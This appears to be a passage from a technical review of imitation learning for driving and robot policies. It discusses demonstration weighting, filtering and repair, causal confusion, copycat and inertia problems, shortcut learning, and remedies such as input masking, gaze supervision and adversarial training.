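Suppose 10% of approaches have cross-traffic, and drivers stop fully in 4.1% of those approaches and 0.1% of approaches on an empty road. They still stop fully 0.5% of the time overall. If each full stop is weighted 199 times as heavily as a rolled stop, full stops make up half of the training signal, but the clone stops in 89% of approaches with traffic and only 17% of those without. To make the clone stop half the time on an empty road, developers would need to weight the full stops on empty roads separately, at about 999 times a rolled stop.

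Automatic weights can make a driving model worse at stopping. Zimmerlin and colleagues started with a common scheme that gives each target speed less weight the more often it occurs. Zero was the most common target speed in their data, so it got a weight of 0.29, compared with 4.76 for one of the rarer speeds. Many of the frames with a target of zero showed a car waiting at a red light, but others showed it stopping for a pedestrian or a stop sign. When the researchers removed the weights, the driving score rose from 82 to 85. They think the low weight let the network ignore short periods of braking.

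Filtering also removes recoveries, and low weights reduce their influence. When an operator misses a grasp and tries again, the demonstration is poor but shows what to do after a miss. This may partly explain why the inexperienced operators' recordings helped the robomimic clone that had memory, though more data of any kind could have the same effect. Chen, Lessing and colleagues warn that their filter can leave the policy with fewer familiar situations, and recommend it only for the last stage of training. In their tests, discarding short segments worked nearly as well as discarding whole demonstrations (93.4% compared with 94.4%). In driving, developers could cut out only the approach to the stop sign and keep the rest of the drive, including the moments when the driver corrected a drift out of the lane.

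### Repairing noisy demonstrations

Some demonstrations are good apart from errors in the recording or the controls. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to repair such demonstrations without labels. They compress the recorded observations and actions with neural networks, then measure how isolated each one is from its nearest neighbours. They trust the least isolated half of the observations and the least isolated half of the actions.

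Next they train two diffusion models on the pairs in which they trust both parts. One reconstructs an observation from its action, and the other reconstructs an action from its observation. When only one part of a pair looks suspect, another network estimates how noisy it is, and the diffusion model for that part repairs it if the noise is large enough. The researchers discard pairs in which both parts look suspect.

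In simulation, this raised a clone's success rate from 44% to 91% at picking up an object, from 68% to 80% at pushing one, and from 46% to 52% at turning a block in a robot hand. The researchers had created the noise by adding random errors to 20–40% of the observations and actions of expert programs. Such errors are more like those of a faulty sensor than a person's bad habits. The method is also sensitive to how much of the data the researchers trust. On the picking task, success fell to 54% when they trusted 90% of it, and to 3% when they trusted only 30%.

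The method treats whatever is unusual as noise. If only 5 of 1,000 approaches included a full stop, the method would be more likely to turn those into rolled stops than to do the reverse. A developer could instead write a program that rewrites the rolled stops as full stops, but it would have to change the camera images as well as the speed, because the original images show the view from a car that never stopped.

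### Labelling quality

Instead of discarding poor demonstrations, developers can add a quality label *c* to each one and train the policy to predict the action from both the observation and the label:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i, c_i)$$

A policy can also be trained with a quality label as an extra input, which is set to "good" when the policy acts. Researchers have tried the same idea on text for language models. At a stop sign, the label could record whether the driver stopped fully. If only 5 of 1,000 approaches were labelled "good", the clone would learn steering from all 1,000 and stopping from those 5, without any extreme weights. But the label can't supply missing examples. If all five drivers stopped for cross-traffic, the network was never trained on the "good" label together with an empty road, so its behaviour there depends on how it generalizes.

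There is less evidence for this approach on robots. Chen, Lessing and colleagues compared it with their filter, labelling each run by whether it had succeeded. On the nut task, the policy succeeded 87.1% of the time with labels, 79.9% without labels and 94.4% with filtering. This is a weak test of labelling because every human and scripted demonstration had succeeded, so the unreliable techniques that the filter removed were all labelled as successes.

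Correct labels are of little use if the learning method can't exploit them, as an older robomimic experiment showed. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure in which they threw the can outside the bin. A plain clone that ignored these outcomes succeeded 64% of the time, while two reinforcement learning methods that used them, trained on the same recordings, succeeded only 45% and 6% of the time. A third, which also used memory, reached 75%, compared with 70% for the clone with memory.

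### What a quality measure can detect

Task success is a useful measure of robot arm demonstrations, because a bad grasp usually drops the object, but it is a poor way to detect norm violations that help the task succeed, such as rolling through a stop sign to save time.

Other measures of quality could favour the violation. Robomimic's less skilled operators took longer, so a developer might treat speed as a sign of skill, but stopping fully at a stop sign also takes longer than rolling through it. Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with a method that prefers varied but predictable demonstrations. In the bin task, that method rated picking the bin up as lower quality than sliding it, because people's movements varied more when they picked it up. If nearly everyone rolls through a stop sign, rolling is also the more predictable behaviour, so the method could favour it.

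Human skill ratings are not a reliable substitute. On the robomimic tasks, this same method selected the data rated highest for operator quality, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. The ratings also measure how well a person handles the robot, which is little help in judging whether a skilled driver obeys the law.

A quality filter can miss violations of any rule it does not check. NAVSIM's developers screened their training scenes by the human driver's score on the benchmark's original measure, with a threshold of 0.8. Guo and colleagues point out that this measure included neither traffic lights nor lane keeping. Among the scenes that passed the screening, they found none in which the human had left the drivable area, which the measure did check. But they found 2,156 that failed a traffic-light check, whether because of real violations or labelling errors.

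## How a policy mistakes a correlate of the human's action for its cause

A car trained only on recordings of careful drivers can still fail to brake. The recordings contain what the driver did and what the sensors picked up, but not which part of the scene the driver was reacting to. The policy has to infer that from correlations, which is how causal confusion arises.

The example of the car that waits for its own brake light comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two identical networks, one of which gets images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the one with the masked view drives well, even though it has less information.

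### Observing the brake light and setting it

Braking and the brake light go together because they share a history. Write *z* for the scene and the driver's action a moment ago. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian, the light is now on, and the pedestrian is probably still in the road, so the driver keeps braking:

$$\text{light} \leftarrow z \rightarrow \text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \text{braking}$$

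Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. No arrow runs from the light to braking, because the driver ignores the light. De Haan and colleagues call *z* a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. When the clone drives, *z* contains the clone's last action instead of the driver's, which breaks the correlation.

To avoid this mistake, a learner would have to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects how slippery a pavement is. Suppose the sprinkler normally runs longer in dry months. The days with the most sprinkling are then mostly days without rain, so the farmer's records mix the effects of the sprinkler and the weather. If the farmer instead sets the sprinkler to run for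 ten minutes every day, its running time no longer depends on the season.

The same distinction applies to the brake light. Writing do(light) for a light that someone has switched on or off from outside, the two probabilities are

$$P(\text{brake}\mid \text{light}) = \sum_z P(\text{brake}\mid z)\,P(z\mid \text{light})$$

$$P(\text{brake}\mid \text{do(light)}) = \sum_z P(\text{brake}\mid z)\,P(z)$$

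Observing the light gives information about what was happening a moment ago, but setting it does not. In the earlier stop-sign recording, the driver brakes for the last 30 of 100 frames and the light comes on one frame late. The driver therefore brakes in all 29 frames with the light on and in one of the 71 frames with it off. If a mechanic rewired the light to switch on at random, the driver would brake in 30% of frames whether it was on or off, but moving the stop sign closer would change when the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can give the right probabilities when variables are set rather than observed only if it has identified the true causes.

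### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues tested whether networks make this mistake by training clones on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One version of each task added the demonstrator's previous action to the input, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit in the corner of the Atari screen. The comparison version replaced the number with random noise or used the ordinary Atari screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

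All the clones predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Clones that didn't receive the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the researchers added demonstrations, while clones that received it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same scores or never reached them. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the other clone but scored lower when it played.

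These comparisons isolate the effect of a single input because nothing else differed, but they are artificial, since the researchers inserted the misleading cue themselves. They don't show whether cloned policies make the same mistake with inputs that engineers would normally include.

A policy can mistake the car's recent path for a cause of the driver's action. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained clones on 2.5 million frames of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. The clones received a camera image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians, which in some versions also included the car's recent path. The researchers tested the clones at two highway locations and six urban intersections that were not in the training data.

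| Overhead view | Recent path shown | Held-out error | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at top | No | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |
| Direction of travel at top | Yes | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 236 | 2.5 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 97 | 6.6 |

The held-out error is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, although the researchers call it perplexity. In the first pair of rows, the typical probability the clone gave to the recorded action rose from 37% to 43%. But on the road, the clone covered about half the distance between interventions and had almost twice as many collisions. Collision rates varied a lot between runs, but the direction of the result was the same for both views and both driving measures.

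Wang and colleagues blame the clone's tendency to overfit the demonstrator's data, but ordinary overfitting would have raised the error on held-out recordings, and here the error fell. The clone had more likely learned a pattern that held when the demonstrator drove but not when the clone did, such as that the car's next turn continues its last one. De Haan and colleagues cite the result as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving, but it doesn't show which cue the clone used. Adding a road map, which contains no past actions, also shortened the distance between interventions, from 269 to 219 in the first view. However, the map also slightly worsened the held-out error, so it may have done harm for a different reason.

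### A stopped car that stays stopped

The best-known natural case involves the car's speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained clones in the CARLA simulator to imitate a program that always obeyed the rules of the road. A clone received a single camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". It needed the speed because a still image doesn't show it.

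Most frames of a stationary car in the recordings come from waits, such as at a red light. If a wait lasts 30 seconds and the recorder saves ten frames a second, the right action is to stay put in about 299 of the 300 frames. The clone therefore learns to associate zero speed with not pressing the throttle. Once it has stopped for any reason, its zero speed makes it more likely to stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

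Driving clones trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data sometimes failed because the car had sat still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of data, and in most conditions the best overall results came from only 10 hours. The extra hours came from the same town and the same program, so they added many more ordinary waits but few new situations.

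Chance also affected which habit a clone learned. When the researchers trained two networks on identical data from different random starting points, one crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop when there was no danger. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, but some cars still got stuck.

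### Repeating the last action

A clone can get stuck even without a speedometer if it can infer its last action from recent images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the previous action is easy to recover from the clone's input. Two consecutive frames are often enough, because the change between them shows whether the car was braking.

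Suppose a driver chooses between the brake and the throttle ten times a second and repeats the previous choice 95% of the time. A policy that always repeats the previous choice matches 95% of the recorded decisions, but if it starts at a standstill with the brake on, it keeps braking and never moves. A policy that ignores its last action and reads the traffic light correctly 90% of the time sets off soon after the light turns green, but it scores only 90% on the recordings, so an open-loop test would rank it below the one that never moves.

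Sampling actions at random from the policy's probabilities does not solve the problem. A copier that gives repeating the last action a 95% probability will wait 20 steps on average, or two seconds, and then set off whether the light is red or green. Yet its average log-probability is about −0.20, better than the −0.33 of a policy that gives the correct response to the light a 90% probability. A policy that used both the light and its last action could beat the copier's score, but using the light would improve its score only on the 5% of decisions where the driver switched.

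Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks, using clones that received the two latest observations. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's in all six. The clones' prediction error was about three times lower for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and nearly 40 times lower for a humanoid. The clones also tended to earn less of the demonstrator's reward on tasks where they were more predictable.

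Predictability is imperfect evidence of copying. A clone that outputs average actions would be more predictable than the demonstrator even if it never copied, because averaging removes any random variation in the demonstrator's behavior. The individual failures are better evidence. Some Half-Cheetah clones never started to move, and a walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

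### Driving benchmarks that reward the car's own speed

The same shortcut can inflate the results of an entire benchmark. Many researchers have tested driving systems on nuScenes, a collection of real drives, by measuring how far a planned path lies from the one the human took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that used inputs such as the car's past path and speed, but no cameras or laser sensors. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems that process the whole scene.

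Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path came from a human driver, so it gave the network the driver's recent choices. They removed the past path and kept the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command. They compared this network with two elaborate camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, and added a measure of how often a planned path hit the edge of the road.

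| Planner | Gets the car's own motion | Average error | Plans that hit the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 m | 3.8% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| Straight on at the current speed | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Small network without cameras | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |

The network without cameras had the lowest error. Even a rule of driving straight at the current speed had a lower error than UniAD or VAD when those models had no information about the car's motion. One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the dataset. But the network without cameras hit the road's edge almost twice as often as the better version of UniAD.

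A good planner should take speed into account, unlike the brake light, because a car travelling at 50 km/h will be about 14 metres further on in a second almost whatever the driver does. Speed becomes a harmful shortcut when the planner uses it in place of the view ahead. Li and colleagues tested for this by changing VAD's inputs. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, the system could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths barely got worse. When they set the speed input to 100 m/s, it produced wildly impractical paths. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers set each input themselves and observed the effect on the plan.

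Benchmark designers can make open-loop tests harder to pass in this way. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that such tests are still meaningful and efficient, and that what matters most is which situations and metrics they use. The road-edge measure supports this, since it exposed a weakness that average error did not show.

The old measure still rewards the shortcut. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, measured an error of 0.65 m for a newer version of UniAD, compared with 0.35 m for the network without cameras. In a photorealistic simulator, UniAD crashed in two thirds of the scenarios. In one of them, a car stood still 20 metres ahead, and UniAD drove into it after four seconds. A hand-written planner that used UniAD's detections went around the car. This planner completed the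 route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD hit a car. In those 31 runs, UniAD had detected enough to avoid the crash, but its learned planner did not use the detections well. Reliance on the car's own motion could explain this, but Look did not vary that input, so other faults in the planner are possible.

### Robots that follow the camera angle or the scene

General-purpose robot policies take a camera image and a written instruction, and developers train them on demonstrations from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to have its own cameras, furniture and small set of tasks, so the appearance of the scene can reveal the task even without the instruction.

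In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a combined dataset of more than a million demonstrations. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can. The training data included both tasks, but in collections from different laboratories.

The researchers then reproduced the problem in a controlled simulation. They built two collections of demonstrations, each with its own range of camera viewpoints, object positions and instructions. They trained policies on both and tested them with the viewpoints swapped. When each collection had little variety, the policies did the task that had gone with the viewpoint in training and never the one they were supposed to do. This happened even to π0, which had been pretrained on large robot datasets.

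Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly tasks and viewpoints are linked when two equally large collections share neither. On a scale from 0, for no link, to 1, where each determines the other, the strength is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C is the sum of the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within the two collections. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the strength falls to one third. The viewpoint still identifies the collection, but that only narrows the task down to four possibilities.

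The formula assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each collection. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on the swapped tests dropped to zero. Variety therefore helps only if it keeps the cue from predicting the task.

In an experiment on a real robot arm, π0 was fine-tuned on demonstrations of one object filmed from one camera and another object filmed from a second camera. When the cameras were swapped in testing, it succeeded 20% of the time and had a shortcut score of 0.6 for following the viewpoint instead of the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0, even though the new recordings included neither of the swapped object-camera pairings.

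A policy can also ignore the instruction when the camera doesn't move. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four recent policies in simulated scenes with six objects each. They left each scene unchanged but asked for a different object from the one in its usual instruction. The policies went for the usual object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in only 0.5 to 13%. With real robots, π0.5, a successor to π0, went for the usual object in 80.8% of trials, and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. Both policies completed over 90% of the simulated tasks when the instruction matched the scene, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

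Jiang and colleagues could still recover the name of the requested object from the policies' internal activity. Changing the instruction altered the actions the policies computed, but it rarely changed which object they picked up.

When the instruction was replaced with an unrelated sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task 66.4% of the time in one group of tasks, but only 11.7% of the time in another, LIBERO-Goal. The other three policies completed the original task between 4 and 12% of the time in LIBERO-Goal. All the LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so a policy can't tell from the scene which one to do. The policies probably learned to depend on the instruction where the training data made it necessary.

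### A correction that cancels itself out

In these examples, better data could in principle break the link between the cue and the action. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that no amount of data removes. They keep a large robot policy fixed and let a human operator take over when it goes wrong. A small network, the residual head, learns from these takeovers to output a correction, which the system adds to the large policy's action. If the large policy chooses *a*_b and the operator chooses *a*_h, the head's training target is *a*_h − *a*_b.

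It seems natural to show the head the action it is supposed to correct. But if the head's output is Δ(*a*_b, *o*), its error is

$$\Delta(a_b,o) - (a_h - a_b) = \big[a_b + \Delta(a_b,o)\big] - a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary clone that predicts the operator's action from scratch. Every correction corresponds to one such clone with the same training score, so learning the correction is the same problem as behavior cloning.

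Suppose the large policy outputs a gripper movement of 10 mm to the right and the operator moves it 4 mm to the right instead. The head's training target is the difference, −6 mm. The head can get −10 by reversing the sign of its input, and then has to learn the operator's entire 4 mm movement from the images. If the large policy had output 20 mm, the target would have been −16 mm and the head would still have had to learn the same 4 mm. The large policy's action cancels out, so a small network trained on a handful of takeovers has to replace it in the situations that were too hard for the large one. More takeovers could make the head a better clone of the operator, but the training target would still not train it to build on the large policy's action.

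Guo and colleagues solved this by giving the head only the size of the large policy's movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 95% with this head, and 40% with a head that received the full action. The number of trials was small, but the drop from 57.5% to 40% is what one would expect from the argument. Leaving out the action makes the cancellation difficult but not impossible, because a large enough head could predict *a*_b from the same images. The case also differs from the brake light example because *a*_b is part of the training target, while the brake light only accompanies braking.

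### Causal confusion or distribution shift

Spencer and colleagues think the causal diagnosis is mistaken and attribute these failures to distribution shift made worse by feedback. In their example, a car at a yellow light brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking because it has just braked. They argue that the diagram in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* contains no true confounding, because the learner can observe every variable in it.

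The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. On its own, the brake light is a confounded cue. In the stop-sign recording, the driver brakes in 100% of the frames where the light is on, but would brake in only 30% if someone switched it on at random. This difference disappears once we account for everything else the driver can see. A driver close to the sign will brake with the light off, whether it is off by itself or because someone has cut the wire. A clone that learned the driver's response to every complete observation would therefore be safe.

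Spencer and colleagues point out that behavior cloning learns this response when given unlimited data that cover every situation and a network that can represent the driver's policy. They conclude that clones fail because the data are limited or the network is unsuitable. The coverage condition is hard to meet. If the brake light came on without delay, no frame would show the car braking near the sign with the light off, and even unlimited recordings of normal driving would not show whether the driver watches the sign or the light.

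Both accounts predict that a clone can do well on held-out recordings and badly on the road. Spencer and colleagues' account also predicts that broader data and better training should eliminate the failures, and some evidence supports this. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had reported weak clones, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks. On standard control tasks, plain clones trained on 25 demonstrations came close to the demonstrator. In Hopper, for example, they scored 3,258 points against the demonstrator's 3,554. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, more demonstrations helped some of the clones that received the previous action.

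Codevilla and colleagues found that the inertia problem got worse with more data. This does not refute Spencer and colleagues, because the extra hours of similar driving did little to improve coverage. It does show that recording more of the same driving can be the wrong response.

Spencer and colleagues accept that a policy would perform poorly, even with unlimited data, if its sensors missed the cause of the human's action. The program that braked for pedestrians hidden behind parked vans is an example.

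A policy can fail under distribution shift without any feedback loop, as the robots that followed the camera angle did. The test combined a viewpoint and an instruction that had never occurred together in training, but the camera was fixed, so the robots' actions could not move it. A policy can also suffer from feedback without having learned a spurious cue, as may happen when a car drifts out of its lane through small steering errors.

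The accounts are therefore compatible for most of these failures, but they suggest different remedies. De Haan and colleagues experiment with the inputs to try to find out which ones matter. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to measure how the clone's situations differ from the demonstrator's, and adjust the training to compensate. Guo and colleagues observe that, whatever researchers call the problem, each form of it has so far needed its own fix or costly help from a human expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

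## Methods for removing spurious cues

Covering the dashboard fixes a driving model that brakes only when the brake light is on, but only because the engineer already knows that the light is the problem. Recordings alone may not be enough to identify a spurious cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* gives an example from MountainCar, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The demonstrator's previous action, a spurious cue, shared 0.65 bits of information with the next action, while the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Once the researchers accounted for the previous moment, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's state depends almost entirely on what came earlier. A standard statistical test would therefore rule out all three, including the true causes.

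Most methods for removing spurious cues add information from experiments, hints from people, or an engineer's knowledge of the cue. One method uses only the recorded demonstrations and spreads the policy's reliance over everything in view.

### Experimenting with the inputs

An observation with *n* separate variables has 2^n possible sets of causes, which is over a billion for 30 variables. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover them all. Each training example comes with a random mask G, a list of *n* zeros and ones, and the network minimizes

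$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\big]$$

Here X is the observation, A is the demonstrator's action and ℓ is the usual cloning loss. Multiplying X by G element by element hides the variables whose entry in G is zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value is zero. After training, each choice of the mask G gives a policy that uses only the unmasked variables.

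The researchers then search for the right mask by letting the policies act:

1. Pick a mask and let its policy attempt the task once.
2. Record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model to all the attempts so far, which gives each variable a weight *w* for how much including it raises the reward.
4. Pick the next mask with a probability proportional to exp(*w*·G), so that variables that have helped appear more often. Repeat, and finally keep the most probable mask.

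The linear model makes the search feasible, since it has one weight per variable, but it can't represent variables that matter only in combination.

In the other version of the search, the researchers run a mixture of the policies, find the situations where the actions differ most between masks, and ask a demonstrator what to do there. For the car with the brake light, these would be moments when the stop sign is near and the light is off. If the demonstrator answers "brake," that counts against every policy that relies on the light.

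Both versions, trial runs and expert queries, identified the true causes on MountainCar and on Hopper, the one-legged robot. Trial runs took tens of attempts. Expert queries also outperformed DAgger, which requests the right action in situations the learner has reached, with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Trial runs helped on all three Atari games, but expert queries did not work there. De Haan and colleagues think agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's score.

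The search also needs variables that it can switch off separately. Images don't come divided into such variables, so for Atari the researchers first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally one for each thing that varies. To test how much this separation matters, they scrambled MountainCar's three variables so that each number mixed all of them. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries.

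Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify which inputs to mask without using a reward or questioning the demonstrator. They only need to choose how each demonstration starts. In the middle of a drive, almost all the variables are correlated because earlier events affected them all. If the experimenter sets the starting state at random, the brake light in the first frame is unrelated to the driver's first action, while the distance to the stop sign is still related to it.

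For each variable in the first frame, their algorithm looks for some part of the starting state that is statistically related both to that variable and to the demonstrator's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the variable. The researchers prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under their assumptions, this never hides a true cause. It may leave some spurious cues in place.

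The tests used two simple simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a dot with a two-jointed arm. Each image contained an added symbol that showed the previous action. On the pole task, the masked clone performed nearly as well as one trained with the symbol painted over by hand. It fell further short on the reaching task, probably because the compressed variables were not cleanly separated. The method would also not help with the stopped car that stays stopped, because speed is part of the starting state and does affect what a driver does next, so the algorithm would correctly keep it.

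### Asking people what mattered

A demonstrator often knows which objects mattered, and saying so can settle what the recordings leave open. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands 10 cm to the left of it. If *c* and *b* are the positions of the cup and the bowl, then *b* = *c* − 10, and the rule

$$\text{target} = (1-k)\,c + k\,(b+10)$$

sends the arm to the cup in every recording, whatever the value of *k*. If someone moves the bowl by 20 cm, the arm misses by 20*k* cm. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, who use the example of the cup and bowl, show more generally that a linear policy has infinitely many such solutions when its inputs are perfectly correlated.

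In one method, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. Software finds the marked or named objects and blacks out the rest of the image. The policy trains on these masked images, and part of its internal representation has to match the markers' measured positions. A second network then learns to produce the same representation from the full images, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech when it works alone.

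Ten people taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, each spending five minutes with hints and five without. They gave about 9 demonstrations with hints and 11 without. The policy trained with hints succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for the policy trained without them. Some of this gain may have come from the markers giving the network the objects' exact positions, rather than from removing distractions. The method also depends on the teacher naming the right things, since the software hides whatever the teacher leaves out.

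Gaze takes less effort to record. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator. For each frame, they made a map *g* with bright spots where the person was looking, and fainter ones for where the person had just looked or was about to look. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\|\phi(\psi(o)) - g\|^2$$

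up to a scaling factor. The first term is the cloning loss. In the second, ψ is the part of the network that processes the image, and φ turns its activity into a map of the same size as *g*. The penalty pushes the network to be most active where the person looked. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

On Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, training with human gaze data raised scores by an average of 27% over plain cloning. In CARLA, it improved the driving score by about 8%, both on routes from the training data and under new combinations of weather and lighting. But people also look at things that don't affect their actions, and their gaze doesn't show what they concluded. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method does not address copycat policies. The evidence of a policy's last action is spread over time, so a map of where to look can't hide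 it.

### Hiding the previous action

When engineers already know which cue is spurious, they can train the network to discard it. Wen and colleagues do this when the cue is the previous action. An encoder compresses the recent observations into a summary, and a decoder predicts the next action from it. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from the summary, while the encoder learns to make this difficult.

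Simply removing everything about the previous action would be a mistake. Actions change slowly, so most of what reveals the last action also helps to predict the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action as well:

$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),a_t\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

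The three terms are the error in predicting the next action *a*_t, the adversary's error in recovering the previous action, and a penalty on how much information the summary carries. μ_t is the summary before the encoder adds random noise.

While a driver waits at a red light, the next action is to brake. That already suggests the last action was braking too, so removing it from the encoder's summary does little to hinder the adversary. When the light turns green, the next action is to press the throttle, but the last was to brake. A summary that still reveals the braking now helps the adversary, so training pushes the encoder to remove that information, and the decoder has to rely on the traffic light.

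Wen and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but not speeds, so a single observation was not enough to determine how the robot was moving. The table gives the average reward on four of the six tasks.

| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, one observation | 1,300 | −38 | 363 | 275 |
| Clone, two observations | 1,750 | 820 | 592 | 293 |
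| Two observations, adversarial method | 2,150 | 1,250 | 1,296 | 1,086 |
| Subset search | – | 714 | 474 | 145 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 2,240 | 1,270 | 2,170 | 1,120 |
| Demonstrator | 2,348 | 1,336 | 2,428 | 1,780 |

On Hopper, the policy trained with an adversary that wasn't given the next action earned a reward of only 322. Policies that earned more reward had higher error on held-out demonstrations. On Hopper, training with the adversary but without the information penalty produced about ten times the plain clone's error on these demonstrations, but more than twice its reward.

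With this method, a simulated humanoid scored only 671, compared with the demonstrator's 4,963. Wen and colleagues also report that the gains were not yet significant when the policy took images as input.

### What a longer memory adds

Removing past observations from a clone's input removes the spurious cue, but it can also remove information the clone needs. Suppose a driver sees a child walk behind a parked van and keeps braking after the child is out of view. The current image shows the van but not the child. The last second of video would show the child, but it would also show the car slowing down, so the clone could learn to brake because it had been braking. In Wen and colleagues' tests, adding a second observation helped the plain clone on all four tasks in the table, even though it also made it possible to copy past actions.

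Newer policies can have the opposite problem. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well each action predicted the next for policies with long histories. Older policies that output a single action were more predictable than the demonstrators, as expected of policies that copy their past actions, while diffusion policies were far less predictable. Part of the diffusion policies' lower predictability may be random variation, because they sample their actions, but Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies make too little use of their past actions.

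Their remedy is therefore almost the reverse of the adversarial method. They train the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones, so it must retain information about them. When the robot acts, the policy generates several candidates and chooses the one whose reconstruction of the past best matches what the robot did. This made the policy's actions about as predictable as the demonstrators'. On tasks that required memory, the policies succeeded up to 80% of the time where existing methods failed completely.

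Later results are less favourable. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) tested past-action prediction separately from the rest of the method. It helped on some tasks but not consistently across amounts of data, and the researchers call its benefit for long histories unclear. *BPP* (2026) found it effective only under certain task conditions, and notes that long histories contain misleading patterns besides past actions. Instead of a long history, BPP gives the policy a few meaningful past frames. For the driver, one of these could be the last frame that showed the child. Torne and colleagues warn that such selections may discard something the policy needs later.

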